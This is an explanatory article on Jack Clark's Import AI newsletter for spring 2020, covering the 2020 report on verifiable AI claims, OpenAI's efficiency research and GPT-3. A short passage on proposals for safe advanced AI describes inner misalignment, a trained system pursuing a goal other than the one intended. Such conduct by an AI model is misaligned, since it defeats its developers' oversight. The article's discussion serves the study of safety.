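# Import AI, April to June 2020: GPT-3 and verifiable claims

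## The newsletter, its writers and its issues of spring 2020

Import AI is Jack Clark's weekly newsletter on artificial intelligence (AI) research and policy, in which he summarises new papers and news and explains why he thinks each matters. Between April and June 2020, its subjects included an expert report on how AI developers could back up claims about their systems, research by the company OpenAI on how fast algorithms were improving, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3. It also covered decisions by Amazon, IBM and Microsoft to limit sales of facial recognition, and the surveillance tools that start-ups offered early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

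Clark is a former journalist. He writes on the newsletter's information page that he covered distributed computing for the technology news site The Register and neural networks for Bloomberg before moving to OpenAI. When he took that job, he told subscribers that it meant explaining AI to journalists, researchers and regulators, and that he would keep writing the newsletter in his spare time. Sources disagree about his title in spring 2020. *Building trustworthy AI systems and combating potential malicious use* (2020), a 22 April episode of the podcast Gradient Dissent, gives it as Strategy and Communications Director, while *Facial recognition exodus, OpenAI's new GPT-3 language model*, an issue of the newsletter Dynamically Typed, gives it as policy director. He later co-founded Anthropic, the AI company that develops the Claude models. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology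 at Georgetown University, lists him as a former research fellow and as a member of the steering committee of the AI Index, a Stanford project that tracks progress in AI.

More than ten thousand experts read Import AI by 2018, according to a biography of Clark in the records of the U.S. House of Representatives (2018). Such biographies usually come from their subjects, so the figure is probably Clark's own. He now describes the newsletter's purpose as making a fast-moving technical world "legible" to many people. He wrote that description after 2020, but issues from that spring already showed the same aim. In *Import AI 197*, Clark (2020) called the newsletter an exercise in getting an overall sense of progress in the field, and in *Import AI 201*, Clark (2020) named "Can we control technology?" as a theme he often wrote about.

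### The parts of an issue

Each issue opens with four to eight items on research and industry news. An item usually has a headline, a joking second line, a few short paragraphs on what the researchers did, and links to the paper and any code or data. The items cover a wide range of subjects. Clark (2020), in *Import AI 193*, described the invisible software accounts that Facebook uses to simulate scammers on its own site. Clark, in *Import AI 203*, covered a vision system for finding kiwifruit and another that estimates the population of refugee camps from drone pictures.

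Many items close with a passage labelled "Why this matters", in which Clark says what he expects to follow from the finding. These expectations can go well beyond the finding itself. In *Import AI 202*, Clark (2020) reported an Uber study in which simulated data plus about 10% of the real data trained a self-driving system almost as well as all the real data did. He inferred that large companies may have economies of scale in data, which could significantly affect competition in AI. This is plausible, but the study did not test it. Clark sometimes tried systems himself. In *Import AI 196*, he fed three papers into the online demonstration of a summarising program and thought only the third summary was of much use, but still predicted decent summaries of scientific work "within a couple of years".

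The section "AI Policy with Matthew van der Merwe" follows the news. Van der Merwe wrote its items and Clark lightly edited them, according to a standing line at the top. In *Import AI 199*, van der Merwe covered OpenAI's research on efficiency. He sometimes added an opinion under "Matthew's view", and Clark occasionally added his own under "Jack's view", as both did in *Import AI 194* (2020). *Import AI 198* had no section by van der Merwe, and Clark covered the policy news himself.

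Issues end with Tech Tales, a very short science fiction story by Clark, and a list of the things that inspired it. Some of the stories are also forecasts. The one in issue 194 is about a swindler in 2022 who uses strangers' faces on video calls. Below it, Clark wrote that he assumed software would learn to copy a voice from a small sample, face-swapping programs would reach ordinary consumers, and ways of proving that a video is genuine would stay weak.

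Issue 203 closed the quarter. Clark (2020), in *Import AI 204*, dated 7 July, apologised for a shorter issue than usual and explained that the pandemic had left him less time to write. These nine issues appeared between mid-April and the end of June:

| Issue | Date (2020) | Among the research and news items | AI policy section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import AI 193 | 14 April | Facebook's simulated users; a contest for energy-efficient language models | US spending on AI research |
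| Import AI 194 | 20 April | Audi's self-driving data; software for AI drones; a social-distancing detector | The report on verifiable claims |
| Import AI 196 | 4 May | Baidu's wins in a city surveillance contest; COVID surveillance drones | Automation of nuclear command |
| Import AI 197 | 11 May | A Chinese benchmark suite; the game NetHack as a test for AI | Sudden jumps in technology; essays on AI governance |
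| Import AI 198 | 18 May | Hateful memes; deepfake software; a US chip plant | None |
| Import AI 199 | 25 May | Drones that film sport; detection of toxic language | OpenAI's *AI and Efficiency* |
| Import AI 201 | 16 June | Limits on facial recognition sales; the history of the YOLO software | 11 proposals for safe advanced AI; an interview on forecasting |
| Import AI 202 | 22 June | New labels for the ImageNet picture collection; bias in photo upscaling; Baidu's exit from the Partnership on AI | The Global Partnership on AI; a European cloud project |
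| Import AI 203 | 29 June | First-person kitchen videos; a simulated robot dog | US visa limits; fiction by GPT-3 |

### Reporting on an employer

Some of the news in Clark's newsletter came from his day job. He and 30 others wrote *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. He also co-wrote the April report on verifiable claims, which are statements about an AI system or its development that outsiders can test against evidence. For each item on OpenAI, it therefore matters who wrote it and whether readers were told of the tie.

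Clark disclosed his part in two publications that the newsletter covered. Van der Merwe wrote the item on the April report, and Clark added beneath it, "I helped out with some of this report", a modest description of co-authorship that still told readers he had a stake. Issue 197 covered a Shanghai institute's collection of essays by 50 experts on AI governance, and Clark noted there that he and some OpenAI colleagues were among the contributors.

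Other items on OpenAI's work had no such note. Van der Merwe did not mention that OpenAI employed the newsletter's editor when he summarized *AI and Efficiency* in issue 199, or when he recommended an interview in issue 201 with Danny Hernandez, who co-wrote that research. In the same issue, Clark described advice from the start-up Hugging Face on training language models and traced it to an earlier OpenAI paper without mentioning his job at OpenAI.

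The omission is hardest to excuse in issue 203, where van der Merwe praised the fiction that the writer Gwern had produced with GPT-3. Clark was an author of the GPT-3 paper, and the item, which was entirely favourable, linked to the OpenAI service through which outside developers could use the model. Coverage elsewhere was more mixed. Dynamically Typed welcomed OpenAI's gradual release of the service but also relayed a complaint by the researcher Anima Anandkumar that GPT-2, the previous model, had produced racist and sexist text. It pointed readers to her exchange with Clark about the complaint, so he knew of the criticism. An item about literary parodies did not need to discuss it, but a line about Clark's employer would have been easy to add.

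Clark had announced his move to OpenAI in the newsletter, so none of this looks like concealment. Leaving most of the OpenAI items to van der Merwe put only a little distance between the company and the text, because Clark still edited it. Van der Merwe did express reservations, cautioning in the efficiency item that nobody knew how well the trend held across tasks or how long it would last. The ties to OpenAI more likely distorted which of the company's work got into the newsletter and how warmly the writers received it.

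### Training, parameters and compute

Much of the technical news that spring concerned neural networks, which are mathematical functions with very many adjustable settings, called parameters. The straight line y = ax + b has two parameters, a and b, and fitting it to a set of points means choosing values that bring the line close to them. A network that handles language or images may have millions or billions of parameters.

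Training is the same kind of fitting on a larger scale. A computer runs examples through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, shifts each parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over the whole set of examples. Compute is the amount of calculation this takes. For a standard network, doubling either the number of parameters or the number of examples roughly doubles the compute. Using a finished model, which researchers call inference, takes far less compute each time, but every use adds to the total. In issue 193, Clark expected inference to eventually account for most of AI's energy consumption as more systems went into service.

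In 2020, developers often pre-trained a model on a large general collection of data and then fine-tuned it, training it more briefly on examples of one task. Facebook did this with some of the systems it tested for recognising hateful memes, in which a sentence and a picture that are harmless alone become cruel together. Clark reported in issue 198 that the systems got about 65% right, compared with about 85% for people. Fine-tuning required a new set of examples for every task, a limitation that Brown and colleagues set out to remove with GPT-3.

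### Chips, rivalry and safety

Compute depends on chips, and few companies can make the most advanced ones. Clark called the political consequences "chiplomacy", meaning that politics drives decisions about the production and consumption of computing capacity. He suggested that compute might become to this century what oil was to the last. His example in issue 198 was an agreement by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that is the world's largest contract chipmaker, to build a $12 billion plant in the United States by 2024. The plant was a small step by his own figures. It would produce about 20,000 wafers (the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips) a month, against hundreds of thousands at TSMC's main sites, and its process might no longer be the newest when it opened. Earlier cases included American pressure on the Dutch government to stop ASML from exporting its most advanced chipmaking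 machines to China, and the move of the RISC-V foundation, which looks after an open chip design, from Delaware to Switzerland so that it could work more easily with people from many countries.

Clark saw the same rivalry in areas other than chips. When Chinese universities and 17 companies proposed AIBench, a set of tests to compete with the mostly American MLPerf, Clark read it as a contest over who sets technical standards. When the Chinese search company Baidu left the Partnership on AI, a US-based forum on AI ethics, Clark took it as a sign that the two countries were losing the ability even to meet. The evidence for that was thin, because nobody outside knew why Baidu had left. Some people cited financial reasons, which puzzled Clark because the company had a net income of almost $1 billion. The United States joined the Global Partnership on AI the same week, the last G7 country to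 do so.

In June 2020 President Trump suspended entry for several groups of foreign workers, including holders of the H-1B visas on which technology firms rely. By one estimate, the order affected 219,000 temporary workers and 158,000 applicants for permanent residence that year. In issue 203 of Clark's newsletter, Van der Merwe drew on CSET research to argue that such limits would weaken American AI in the long run. More than half of Silicon Valley start-ups had at least one immigrant founder, and CSET expected demand for AI workers to exceed the domestic supply. He gave equal weight to the suffering of people whose plans the order disrupted.

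In Clark's issue 196, van der Merwe wrote about automation in nuclear command, the systems that warn leaders of an attack and let them order a response. The US Department of Defense had asked for $7 billion in its 2021 budget to modernise these systems in general, not specifically to automate them. Many of the systems are old, and hypersonic missiles and cyberattacks give leaders less time and more information to weigh, so some military analysts wanted more automation. Only a few proposed letting an AI system decide on a launch. Van der Merwe argued that luck and human judgement had stopped past false alarms from ending in a nuclear strike, and he gave three reasons to distrust machines in that role. First, there has never been a nuclear war for a system to learn from. Second, people under stress tend to defer to automated systems even when the final decision is theirs, which has contributed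 to several air crashes. Third, if rival powers automate without understanding one another's systems, an error in one could set off a response in another. The disagreement is over whether automation would give leaders more time to judge a warning or weaken the judgement that had worked before. Van der Merwe also asked why anyone should keep nuclear arsenals minutes from launch.

In issue 197, Van der Merwe discussed ten cases, gathered by the research organisation AI Impacts, in which a technology advanced more in a single jump than it would have in a century at its earlier pace. In one case, the highest temperature at which any known material conducts electricity without resistance had risen by about 0.4 degrees a year since 1911, then jumped from 30 to over 90 kelvin in 1987. He concluded that a similar jump in AI was hard to rule out. The cases don't support a stronger conclusion, because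 they were picked for being jumps and so give little idea of how often jumps happen.

If one did happen, there would be little time left to work out how to make the resulting systems safe. In issue 201 van der Merwe recommended *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety. He did not summarise the proposals, but he listed the four tests that the post applies to each:

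- **Outer alignment:** whether the objective that developers set is what people really want. A shop that wants satisfied customers but trains its system to collect five-star ratings fails here.
- **Inner alignment:** whether the trained system pursues that objective, and not some other goal that happened to go along with high ratings during training.
- **Training competitiveness:** whether a group that leads in building advanced AI could adopt the method and keep its lead.
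- **Performance competitiveness:** whether the finished system would work as well as the alternatives.

The last two are there because a safe method protects nobody if developers have strong reasons to avoid it.

Clark's own items dealt more with whether researchers can hold a technology back by choice. Joseph Redmon created YOLO, a free and widely used program for finding objects in images. He gave up computer vision research because of its military uses and its threat to privacy. Other developers soon released a fourth version, about 10% more accurate than the third, and by mid-June another developer had published a fifth. Clark wrote of the "inherent inevitability" of certain kinds of technical progress. YOLO is a favorable example for that view, since Redmon's code was already public when he stopped.

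The makers of DeepFaceLab, free software for swapping faces in video, similarly defended publishing it by arguing that suppression would only confine the methods to a few experts and leave policymakers unprepared. Clark was unsure that full openness was wise, given that most deepfakes were pornography. That year NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, required authors to add a statement on the broader impacts of their work. Critics expected vague reasoning from people writing outside their field. Clark thought the criticism was valid but argued that the statements would become more rigorous if more researchers thought about impacts.

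## The April 2020 report on claims that outsiders can check

By early 2020 more than 80 AI organisations, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had published principles for developing the technology responsibly. The principles were not binding, and people outside an organisation often had no good way to check whether it followed them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) argued that developers should earn trust by making claims that others can test, and proposed ten mechanisms to help them do so. The report compared AI with air travel, where passengers rely on the technologies, laws and institutions behind a plane rather than on its manufacturer's advertised commitment to safety. It added that recent crashes had shown that even these safeguards can fail.

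A verifiable claim must be precise enough that evidence could count against it. A promise to follow a published protocol for handling user data is much better than a promise to act in society's interests, which is too vague. The standard is looser than formal verification, which mathematically proves that a program meets its specification. For example, an auditor who reads a company's test records gains evidence but still has room for doubt.

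Clark made the same case more simply in his April interview with the podcast Gradient Dissent. He compared a company that says it values safety to a politician on the campaign trail, who can offer little proof to back up their many promises (Weights & Biases transcript, *Jack Clark — Building Trustworthy AI Systems*).

Brundage and colleagues also argued that companies would be less tempted to neglect safety if they could check each other's testing. A company that cannot tell whether its rivals test their systems carefully may fear losing its lead by being careful itself. States face a harder version of this problem with weapons, because no higher authority enforces their agreements and a state that suspects cheating may cheat first. The researchers thought arms control works best when the line between banned and permitted weapons is clear and few states have to agree. Neither condition holds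 well for military AI. The researchers expected a broad ban to fail, but thought states might agree to prohibit specific uses if they could verify compliance.

### Who wrote the report

The report has 59 authors from 30 institutions, including universities, think tanks, Google and Intel. Ten authors, including Clark, gave OpenAI as an affiliation. The work began at a workshop in San Francisco in April 2019 with 35 participants. Specialists then drafted the parts on their own fields, and the lead authors narrowed the subject from trust in general to verifiable claims. Being listed as an author did not mean endorsing everything in the text.

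A group like this can say with authority what information auditors lack, or why nobody can compare two companies' figures for compute, but its judgement alone cannot show that a mechanism would work. The case for most of the ten mechanisms rests on precedents such as financial audits, flight recorders and rewards for finding software bugs, and the authors accepted that these carry over imperfectly. They also acknowledged that fewer than a third of the workshop's participants were women, and that people of colour, disabled people and low-income communities were under-represented. This matters because, according to the authors, marginalised communities are often the most harmed by AI.

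Developers also had an interest in the result. None of the ten recommendations is for a law to compel developers, although the report accepts in its conclusion that regulation will be necessary.

### Institutions: audits, red teams, bounties and incidents

Third-party audits address the most basic obstacle, which is that outsiders cannot see a developer's internal information. Some secrecy is legitimate, since a company may hold personal data, trade secrets or a system that others could misuse, but secrecy also helps it avoid scrutiny. An independent auditor can examine the private material under agreed conditions and report whether a claim holds. Brundage and colleagues described several arrangements, from a body with government-backed powers of sanction to internal audits that a company publishes in part. They recommended only that a coalition set up a task force to research how to conduct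 and fund audits.

That caution arose because nobody had established techniques for auditing AI, and it was unclear who would pay. An auditor paid by the developer has a motive to please it. The report argued in response that financial auditors have reputations to protect, but this is less reassuring in a new field where no auditor has much of a reputation yet. The report also considered licences for auditors, and a "regulatory market" in which a government sets a required outcome, such as a level of safety, and private bodies compete to design and run the oversight.

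A red team attacks a plan, an organisation or a system to find its weaknesses before an enemy does. Developers need one because they tend to overlook failures and misuses that someone who thinks like an attacker would look for. The April 2020 report recommended running such exercises and sharing the methods. In the Weights & Biases interview, Clark explained how competitors could share methods without exposing their products. OpenAI had published some of the ways it probed GPT-2 for bias, then emailed its methodology to people at other companies. Those people could not discuss their own models, but they could say whether the probes seemed sensible. However, if sharing leads every team to use the same approach, they may all miss the same flaw and feel safer than they should.

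Brundage and colleagues recommended that AI developers pilot bounties for outsiders who find bias and safety problems. Software companies had already paid many millions of dollars in similar bounties for security bugs. Outsiders at the time had little incentive to look for problems in AI systems and no formal way to report them, so people who noticed one often took it to social media or the press. Some problems also take substantial analysis to find, as when Ziad Obermeyer and his colleagues uncovered racial bias in an algorithm that affected millions of patients.

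The comparison with software bugs is weakest for repairs, because a developer may have no ready fix for a bias in a trained model. A payment can still be worthwhile if users learn of the limitation. The company also has to decide how much to pay for each finding and how soon to disclose it. An unclaimed bounty is weak evidence that a system is sound, because few people may be looking for flaws.

The report defines an incident as undesired or unexpected behaviour by an AI system that causes harm or could do so. A company that reports an incident bears the embarrassment, while everyone, including its competitors, benefits from the lesson. According to the report, companies were therefore unlikely to share much on their own. It proposed that a trusted third party collect incident reports under a non-disclosure agreement and anonymise them, and that researchers look for patterns in the resulting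 database. The Partnership on AI had already begun a database of publicly known cases. The report recommended that companies share more information about incidents, routinely and through joint channels. Even then, outsiders could not tell how many incidents went unreported.

### Software: records, explanations and privacy

Audit trails are logs of how people designed, trained, tested and used a system. Investigators need them to reconstruct how an accident happened, and outsiders need them to check a developer's account of its work. Aircraft carry flight recorders for this purpose, and industries such as nuclear power have detailed standards for the records that engineers must keep. AI had no equivalent, so the report recommended that standards bodies write audit-trail requirements for safety-critical uses of AI and publish them free of charge.

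Interpretability research tries to explain how a model reaches its outputs. This matters for verification because claims about a system are hard to check if nobody understands how it works inside. A useful explanation has to make sense to its reader and be faithful to what the model does. Faithfulness is difficult to test, since researchers rarely have a correct answer to compare with, and a clear but false explanation can create undeserved trust in the system. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* recommended supporting interpretability research aimed at risk assessment and auditing.

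Privacy-preserving machine learning is a set of techniques for training or using models while protecting the data. Federated learning, for example, leaves each person's data on their phone and sends a central server only changes to the model. The model may still memorise some of the data, so developers can add differential privacy, which uses controlled random noise to obscure each individual's data.

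Noise can do this in a survey, for example. Each person privately flips a coin. On heads they answer a sensitive yes-or-no question truthfully, and on tails they flip again and say "yes" for heads or "no" for tails. If the true share of "yes" is *p*, the expected share of "yes" answers is *p*/2 + 1/4. When 40% say yes, the best estimate of *p* is therefore 30%, but any one person's "yes" may have come from the second flip. Typical developers lacked the skills to apply such methods, and there were few common standards for comparing the methods. Brundage and colleagues recommended shared tools with standard measures of performance.

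### Hardware: secure chips and measured compute

A secure enclave is an isolated part of a computer that protects data even if an attacker controls the rest. Phones use one to store the facial data that unlocks them. Enclaves were available on ordinary processors, where the loss of performance could be small. In one test, training an image network inside an enclave took 12.9 minutes for each pass through the data instead of 12.3, and accuracy fell from 92.4% to 90.8%. But the most demanding AI work was moving to specialised chips, and designing protection for each new generation of chips could be expensive. The report recommended that industry and universities develop security features for AI chips or agree on best practice without them.

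Developers often published the amount of compute behind a result, but they counted it in different ways. A calculation with 8-bit numbers is less demanding for a chip than one with 64-bit numbers, and many training runs mix levels of precision, so a simple count of operations can mislead. Counting is also harder when a project uses several kinds of chip or starts from an already trained model. Brundage and colleagues recommended that at least one laboratory account for the compute used in a single project in great detail and report whether others could adopt the method.

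Better figures would let an auditor compare a company's computing capacity with the amount its audited project used. If the company's chips can perform 100 units of calculation in a year and the project used 30, the auditor can ask about the other 70 and may find related work that the company had not disclosed. The gap alone would not prove that such work exists, because the chips may have run other products or stood idle. The authors did not want to require full accounting from everyone, because it would cost money and outsiders might not understand the results. They thought the growth of cloud computing would help, since a standard adopted by a few large providers could cover much of AI development.

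Outsiders also need their own compute to reproduce or test a large system, so the last recommendation was that governments pay for much more of it at universities. Clark told the Weights & Biases podcast that OpenAI was in effect lobbying governments for this. He preferred credits that researchers could spend with any of several cloud companies. He said governments that had bought supercomputers wanted academics to use them, but most AI experiments needed simpler machines, and many researchers would be content with a server containing eight graphics chips.

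### Testing a claim about bias

If a bank says of its lending software, "This system was tested for bias," an outsider can do almost nothing to check the claim, because the bank hasn't said what it means by bias. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for loans, and 600 of the men and 400 of the women would repay. A system that approves exactly those people treats good borrowers of both sexes alike, but it fails a test that requires equal approval rates, because it approves 60% of men and 40% of women.

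The bank could make a better claim by naming the version of the software, the groups, the measure of fairness, the test data and the largest gap it found. Safety engineers have a way of organising the next step, which Brundage and colleagues recommended as a model for AI. They set out the claim, the evidence, and the argument that connects the two. For the bank, the mechanisms could contribute the following:

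| Mechanism | Evidence about the claim | What stays unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Audit trail | Dated records of the test, its data and the software version | Whether the test was a good one |
| Third-party audit | An independent repeat of the test on confidential records | Groups, measures and later versions outside the audit's terms |
| Red team exercise | Attempts to provoke unfair decisions, such as changing only an applicant's name | Flaws that nobody on the team thinks of |
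| Bias bounty | Cases found by people with other knowledge and experience | Patterns that appear only in private data |
| Incident sharing | Unfair decisions discovered after launch | Cases that nobody notices or reports |
| Interpretability | Signs of which details drove a decision | Whether the explanation is faithful to the model |
| Privacy techniques and secure hardware | Protection for private records during an audit | Whether the decisions are fair |
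| Compute measurement and academic compute | Means for outsiders to repeat costly tests | Whether the bank chose a suitable measure of fairness |

In the interview, Clark gave a similar example of a developer that has checked its system for bias. The developer offers a bounty, and also hires an auditor if the system will affect people's finances. It then asks the public to trust those results instead of its own word. Clark was right that bounties and audits work better together, because a bounty reaches people an auditor would not think to consult, and an auditor can see records the public cannot. Neither can settle which measure of fairness the bank should use, or make it withdraw a system that fails.

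### Limits and objections

Brundage and colleagues themselves noted that people harmed by a system may lack the power to change it even after someone has proved a claim false. They also warned that people may not check claims even when they can, since consumers who care about privacy often choose convenience. Narrow claims are also easier to verify than the broad ones that matter most to the public. For example, a developer can show how a system scored on one measure of safety far more easily than it can show that the system is safe.

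Van der Merwe presented the report in issue 194 of Clark's newsletter. He called it a great report, but thought that safety as a whole was too general a goal to turn into an easily verifiable claim. His summary mentioned six of the ten mechanisms and left out third-party audits, a serious omission because much of the other evidence needs an independent person to examine it. In a note beneath the item, Clark set a fair test, which was whether organisations would try the mechanisms within a year or so and produce evidence of how well they worked.

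The podcast's host asked the more basic question of why AI should be different from the other technology he relied on every day, including the devices on his home network, without knowing of any verifiable claims about it. Clark answered that engineers can define the behaviour of most older software, but nobody can list in advance everything a neural network will do. He agreed that verifying everything would be absurd, and said the tools were for a few critical situations, such as decisions about a person's finances. His answer is reasonable, but it leaves governments to decide which situations count as critical.

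### Outside evaluation and incident reporting by 2026

By late 2026 outside evaluation had gone well beyond a task force. In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

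These arrangements give evaluators privileged access to private material, much like the audits described in the 2020 report. They are voluntary, and the developer agrees the terms with the evaluator. Readers have to trust that a redaction protects a real secret rather than hiding an awkward finding.

The law now requires some incident reporting. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to report serious incidents to its AI Office. California's requirement covers dangers such as catastrophic harm and loss of control over a model, so it would not apply to the bank's lending software.

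### The duties of researchers who publish

Most of the ten mechanisms apply to organisations. Clark thought that individual researchers had duties too. The podcast's host instinctively resisted codes of ethics for AI projects, and asked whether he should also publish one with a toaster. Clark conceded that it was unfair to expect researchers to master ethics and geopolitics as well, but said no other team was ready to take over all of that responsibility. He pointed out that chemists learn how to make explosives, so society wants them to have strong ethics. Clark expected change to come from small decisions by very many people.

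That year NeurIPS introduced impact statements, which asked every author for one such decision. In issue 198, Clark passed on advice from a guide by researchers in industry and universities. It told authors to discuss risks as well as benefits, be open about uncertainty, consider impacts even for theoretical work, and say whether their work would reach users directly or mainly serve other researchers. Following this advice makes a statement less vague, but reviewers can't easily check a forecast of social effects when the paper appears. Clark looked forward to studies comparing how different authors approached the task, which would at least show whether they took it seriously.

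DeepFaceLab's makers also gave reasons for publishing, but Clark noticed that their warning about unprepared policymakers was quoted from a 2019 paper on another face-swapping method. The warning fits DeepFaceLab less well, because policymakers can learn what is possible from a description of the method, without everyone having a finished program that makes it easy. But the basic components of deepfakes were already public, so withholding one program might not have delayed misuse for long.

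Clark had seen the opposite mistake at OpenAI, which at first withheld GPT-2 for fear of misuse and later released it in full. He told Weights & Biases that the company had worried more about later versions than about the one it had, and that there turned out to be relatively little misuse. He would still release such a model in stages, but would study its biases and possible misuses earlier. He also expected that by 2025 researchers would be able to generate short videos of specific people, and that they could not keep putting everything online at once when systems were that capable. He suggested, as one alternative, that developers keep the model and let people use it through a service the developer controls. OpenAI did this with GPT-3 less than two months later.

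## Measurements of algorithmic efficiency and of GPT-3

Compute alone is a poor guide to AI progress, because better algorithms achieve more with the same amount of it. OpenAI published two pieces of research in May 2020 that took opposite approaches. *AI and Efficiency* measured how much less compute newer methods needed to reach a fixed level of performance. The GPT-3 paper kept an existing method almost unchanged and tested what a far larger model could do.

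### Less compute for the same accuracy

Hernandez and Brown (2020) used AlexNet, the 2012 image network that set off the wave of interest in neural networks, as the baseline in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, the paper behind *AI and Efficiency*. Their copy of AlexNet had the correct label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the test pictures in ImageNet. They then trained later networks, mostly from public code, and measured how much compute each one used to match that score. They calculated compute by multiplying the operations per picture by the number of pictures in the collection and the number of passes through it.

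AlexNet took 90 passes at 0.77 billion operations a picture. EfficientNet-b0, a network from 2019, took 4 passes at 0.39 billion. Both used the same pictures, so EfficientNet-b0 reduced the compute needed by a factor of (90 × 0.77) ÷ (4 × 0.39), or about 44. The compute needed therefore halved roughly five and a half times in seven years, or once every 16 months. Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip every two years, would have cut the cost by a factor of only 11 in that time. Some newer networks needed more compute than AlexNet. VGG-11, for example, needed 38% more to reach the same score, although it ended up more accurate. The trend follows only the network that needed the least compute at each date.

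OpenAI reported faster gains on other tasks, over shorter periods. In English-to-French translation, the Transformer design matched an earlier system, seq2seq, three years later with 61 times less compute. In the board game Go, AlphaZero reached the level of AlphaGo Zero about a year later with 8 times less compute. The Go result came from a single research group, so Hernandez and Brown did not treat it as a trend for a whole field.

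The 44-fold figure depends on some choices. AlexNet had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 passes through the training data. If its creators had stopped there, the efficiency gain would have been 30-fold, though the halving time would barely change, at about 17 months. For every network except AlexNet, Hernandez and Brown also made the training adjustments shrink more smoothly, which often raised the measured efficiency two to four times. On the other hand, they did little else to tune the newer networks for this modest target.

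A fixed target also misses the progress that first made it reachable. No system before AlexNet had reached 79.1%, so nobody knows how much compute the methods of 2011 would have needed. Hernandez and Brown thought such new capabilities were probably a larger part of progress than the reductions in compute they could measure. Van der Merwe's caution about other tasks was justified, because the few tasks Hernandez and Brown measured had all attracted heavy investment and visible success. They acknowledged that gains on some reasoning tasks might be small.

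### The arithmetic of a yearly doubling

In issue 199 of Clark's newsletter, van der Merwe combined the efficiency trend with the falling price of hardware and put the real improvement at about 100% a year. If the compute needed for a task halves every 16 months, the same compute can do 2^(12/16), or about 1.7, times as much after a year. A dollar also bought about 20% more compute each year. Together, these gains let a dollar of compute do about 1.7 × 1.2, or roughly 2, times as much each year as the year before.

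The rate varies greatly by task. In translation, a 61-fold saving over three years works out to a factor of about 3.9 a year, or nearly 4.7 with cheaper hardware included. The doubling therefore applies to image recognition at AlexNet's level, not to AI in general.

Hernandez and Brown did a similar calculation for the largest experiments. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in these had grown 300,000-fold, and efficiency on the AlexNet test had improved 25-fold. They multiplied these to get a 7.5-million-fold increase in "effective" compute. They called this part of their paper more speculative, since it applied a rate of improvement from image recognition to systems that played games or processed language.

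Van der Merwe told readers that OpenAI would track efficiency in public, but OpenAI soon stopped updating its online page for new records, *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* (2020). As of January 2025, the page's last update was on 1 June 2020, a week after the issue came out.

Other researchers extended the work to language models. Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That would amount to a 22,000-fold gain by 2023. Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), looked for the sources of such a gain. By removing individual improvements from small models, they could explain less than a tenfold gain. Untested improvements might bring the total to just under a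 hundredfold. Most of the rest came from the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, and the benefit of that switch grew with the amount of compute.

If they are right, efficiency improves at different rates for models of different sizes. Someone training small models would have seen far slower progress than a company at the frontier, and multiplying every budget by the same 1.7 would be a mistake.

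### How GPT-3 works

GPT-3 is a Transformer that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Brown and colleagues released the GPT-3 paper on 28 May, three days after issue 199. They trained the model on 300 billion tokens from web pages, books and Wikipedia. At each point in the text, the model assigned a probability to every token, and training adjusted its parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, compared with 1.5 billion for GPT-2 and 17 billion for the largest comparable model before it.

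Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller versions, the smallest with 125 million parameters, to see how performance changed with size. They measured error by the loss, which rises as the model gives the real next token a lower probability. Across the models, the loss followed the curve L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048), where C is the compute used in training. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.048), or about 0.9, so each further cut of about a tenth requires ten times as much compute.

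Developers then had to decide how to divide a budget between a bigger model and longer training. In issue 201, Clark passed on advice from Hugging Face that big models are surprisingly efficient. A large model learns more from each example, so training one briefly can take less compute than training a small one until it stops improving. But *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) found that models of GPT-3's generation were too large for the amount of text they were trained on. The paper's model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters, was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, and outperformed GPT-3.

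What set the GPT-3 paper apart was the way its authors tested the model. They did not fine-tune it for each task but put the task into the prompt, the text that the model continues. A prompt for translation could look like this:

```
Translate English to French:
bread => pain
apple => pomme
cheese =>
```

The most probable continuation is "fromage". This is few-shot learning, in which the examples affect the output without changing the model's parameters. Brown and colleagues usually supplied between 10 and 100 examples, as many as would fit. In a one-shot test they gave a single example, and in a zero-shot test only the instruction. They were unsure to what extent the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training. The model clearly does not learn French from the two words in the translation prompt.

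### Strong and weak results

The scores below are percentages, or a closely related measure of overlap with the right answer. Every earlier system except the one for LAMBADA had been fine-tuned for its task.

| Test | Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Supply the last word of a passage | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| TriviaQA | Answer trivia questions from memory | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
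| CoQA | Answer questions in a conversation about a text | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| Natural Questions | Answer real search queries from memory | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| RACE-h | Pass high-school English reading tests | 45.5 | 45.9 | 46.8 | 90.0 |
| DROP | Reason about numbers in a text | 23.6 | 34.3 | 36.5 | 89.1 |

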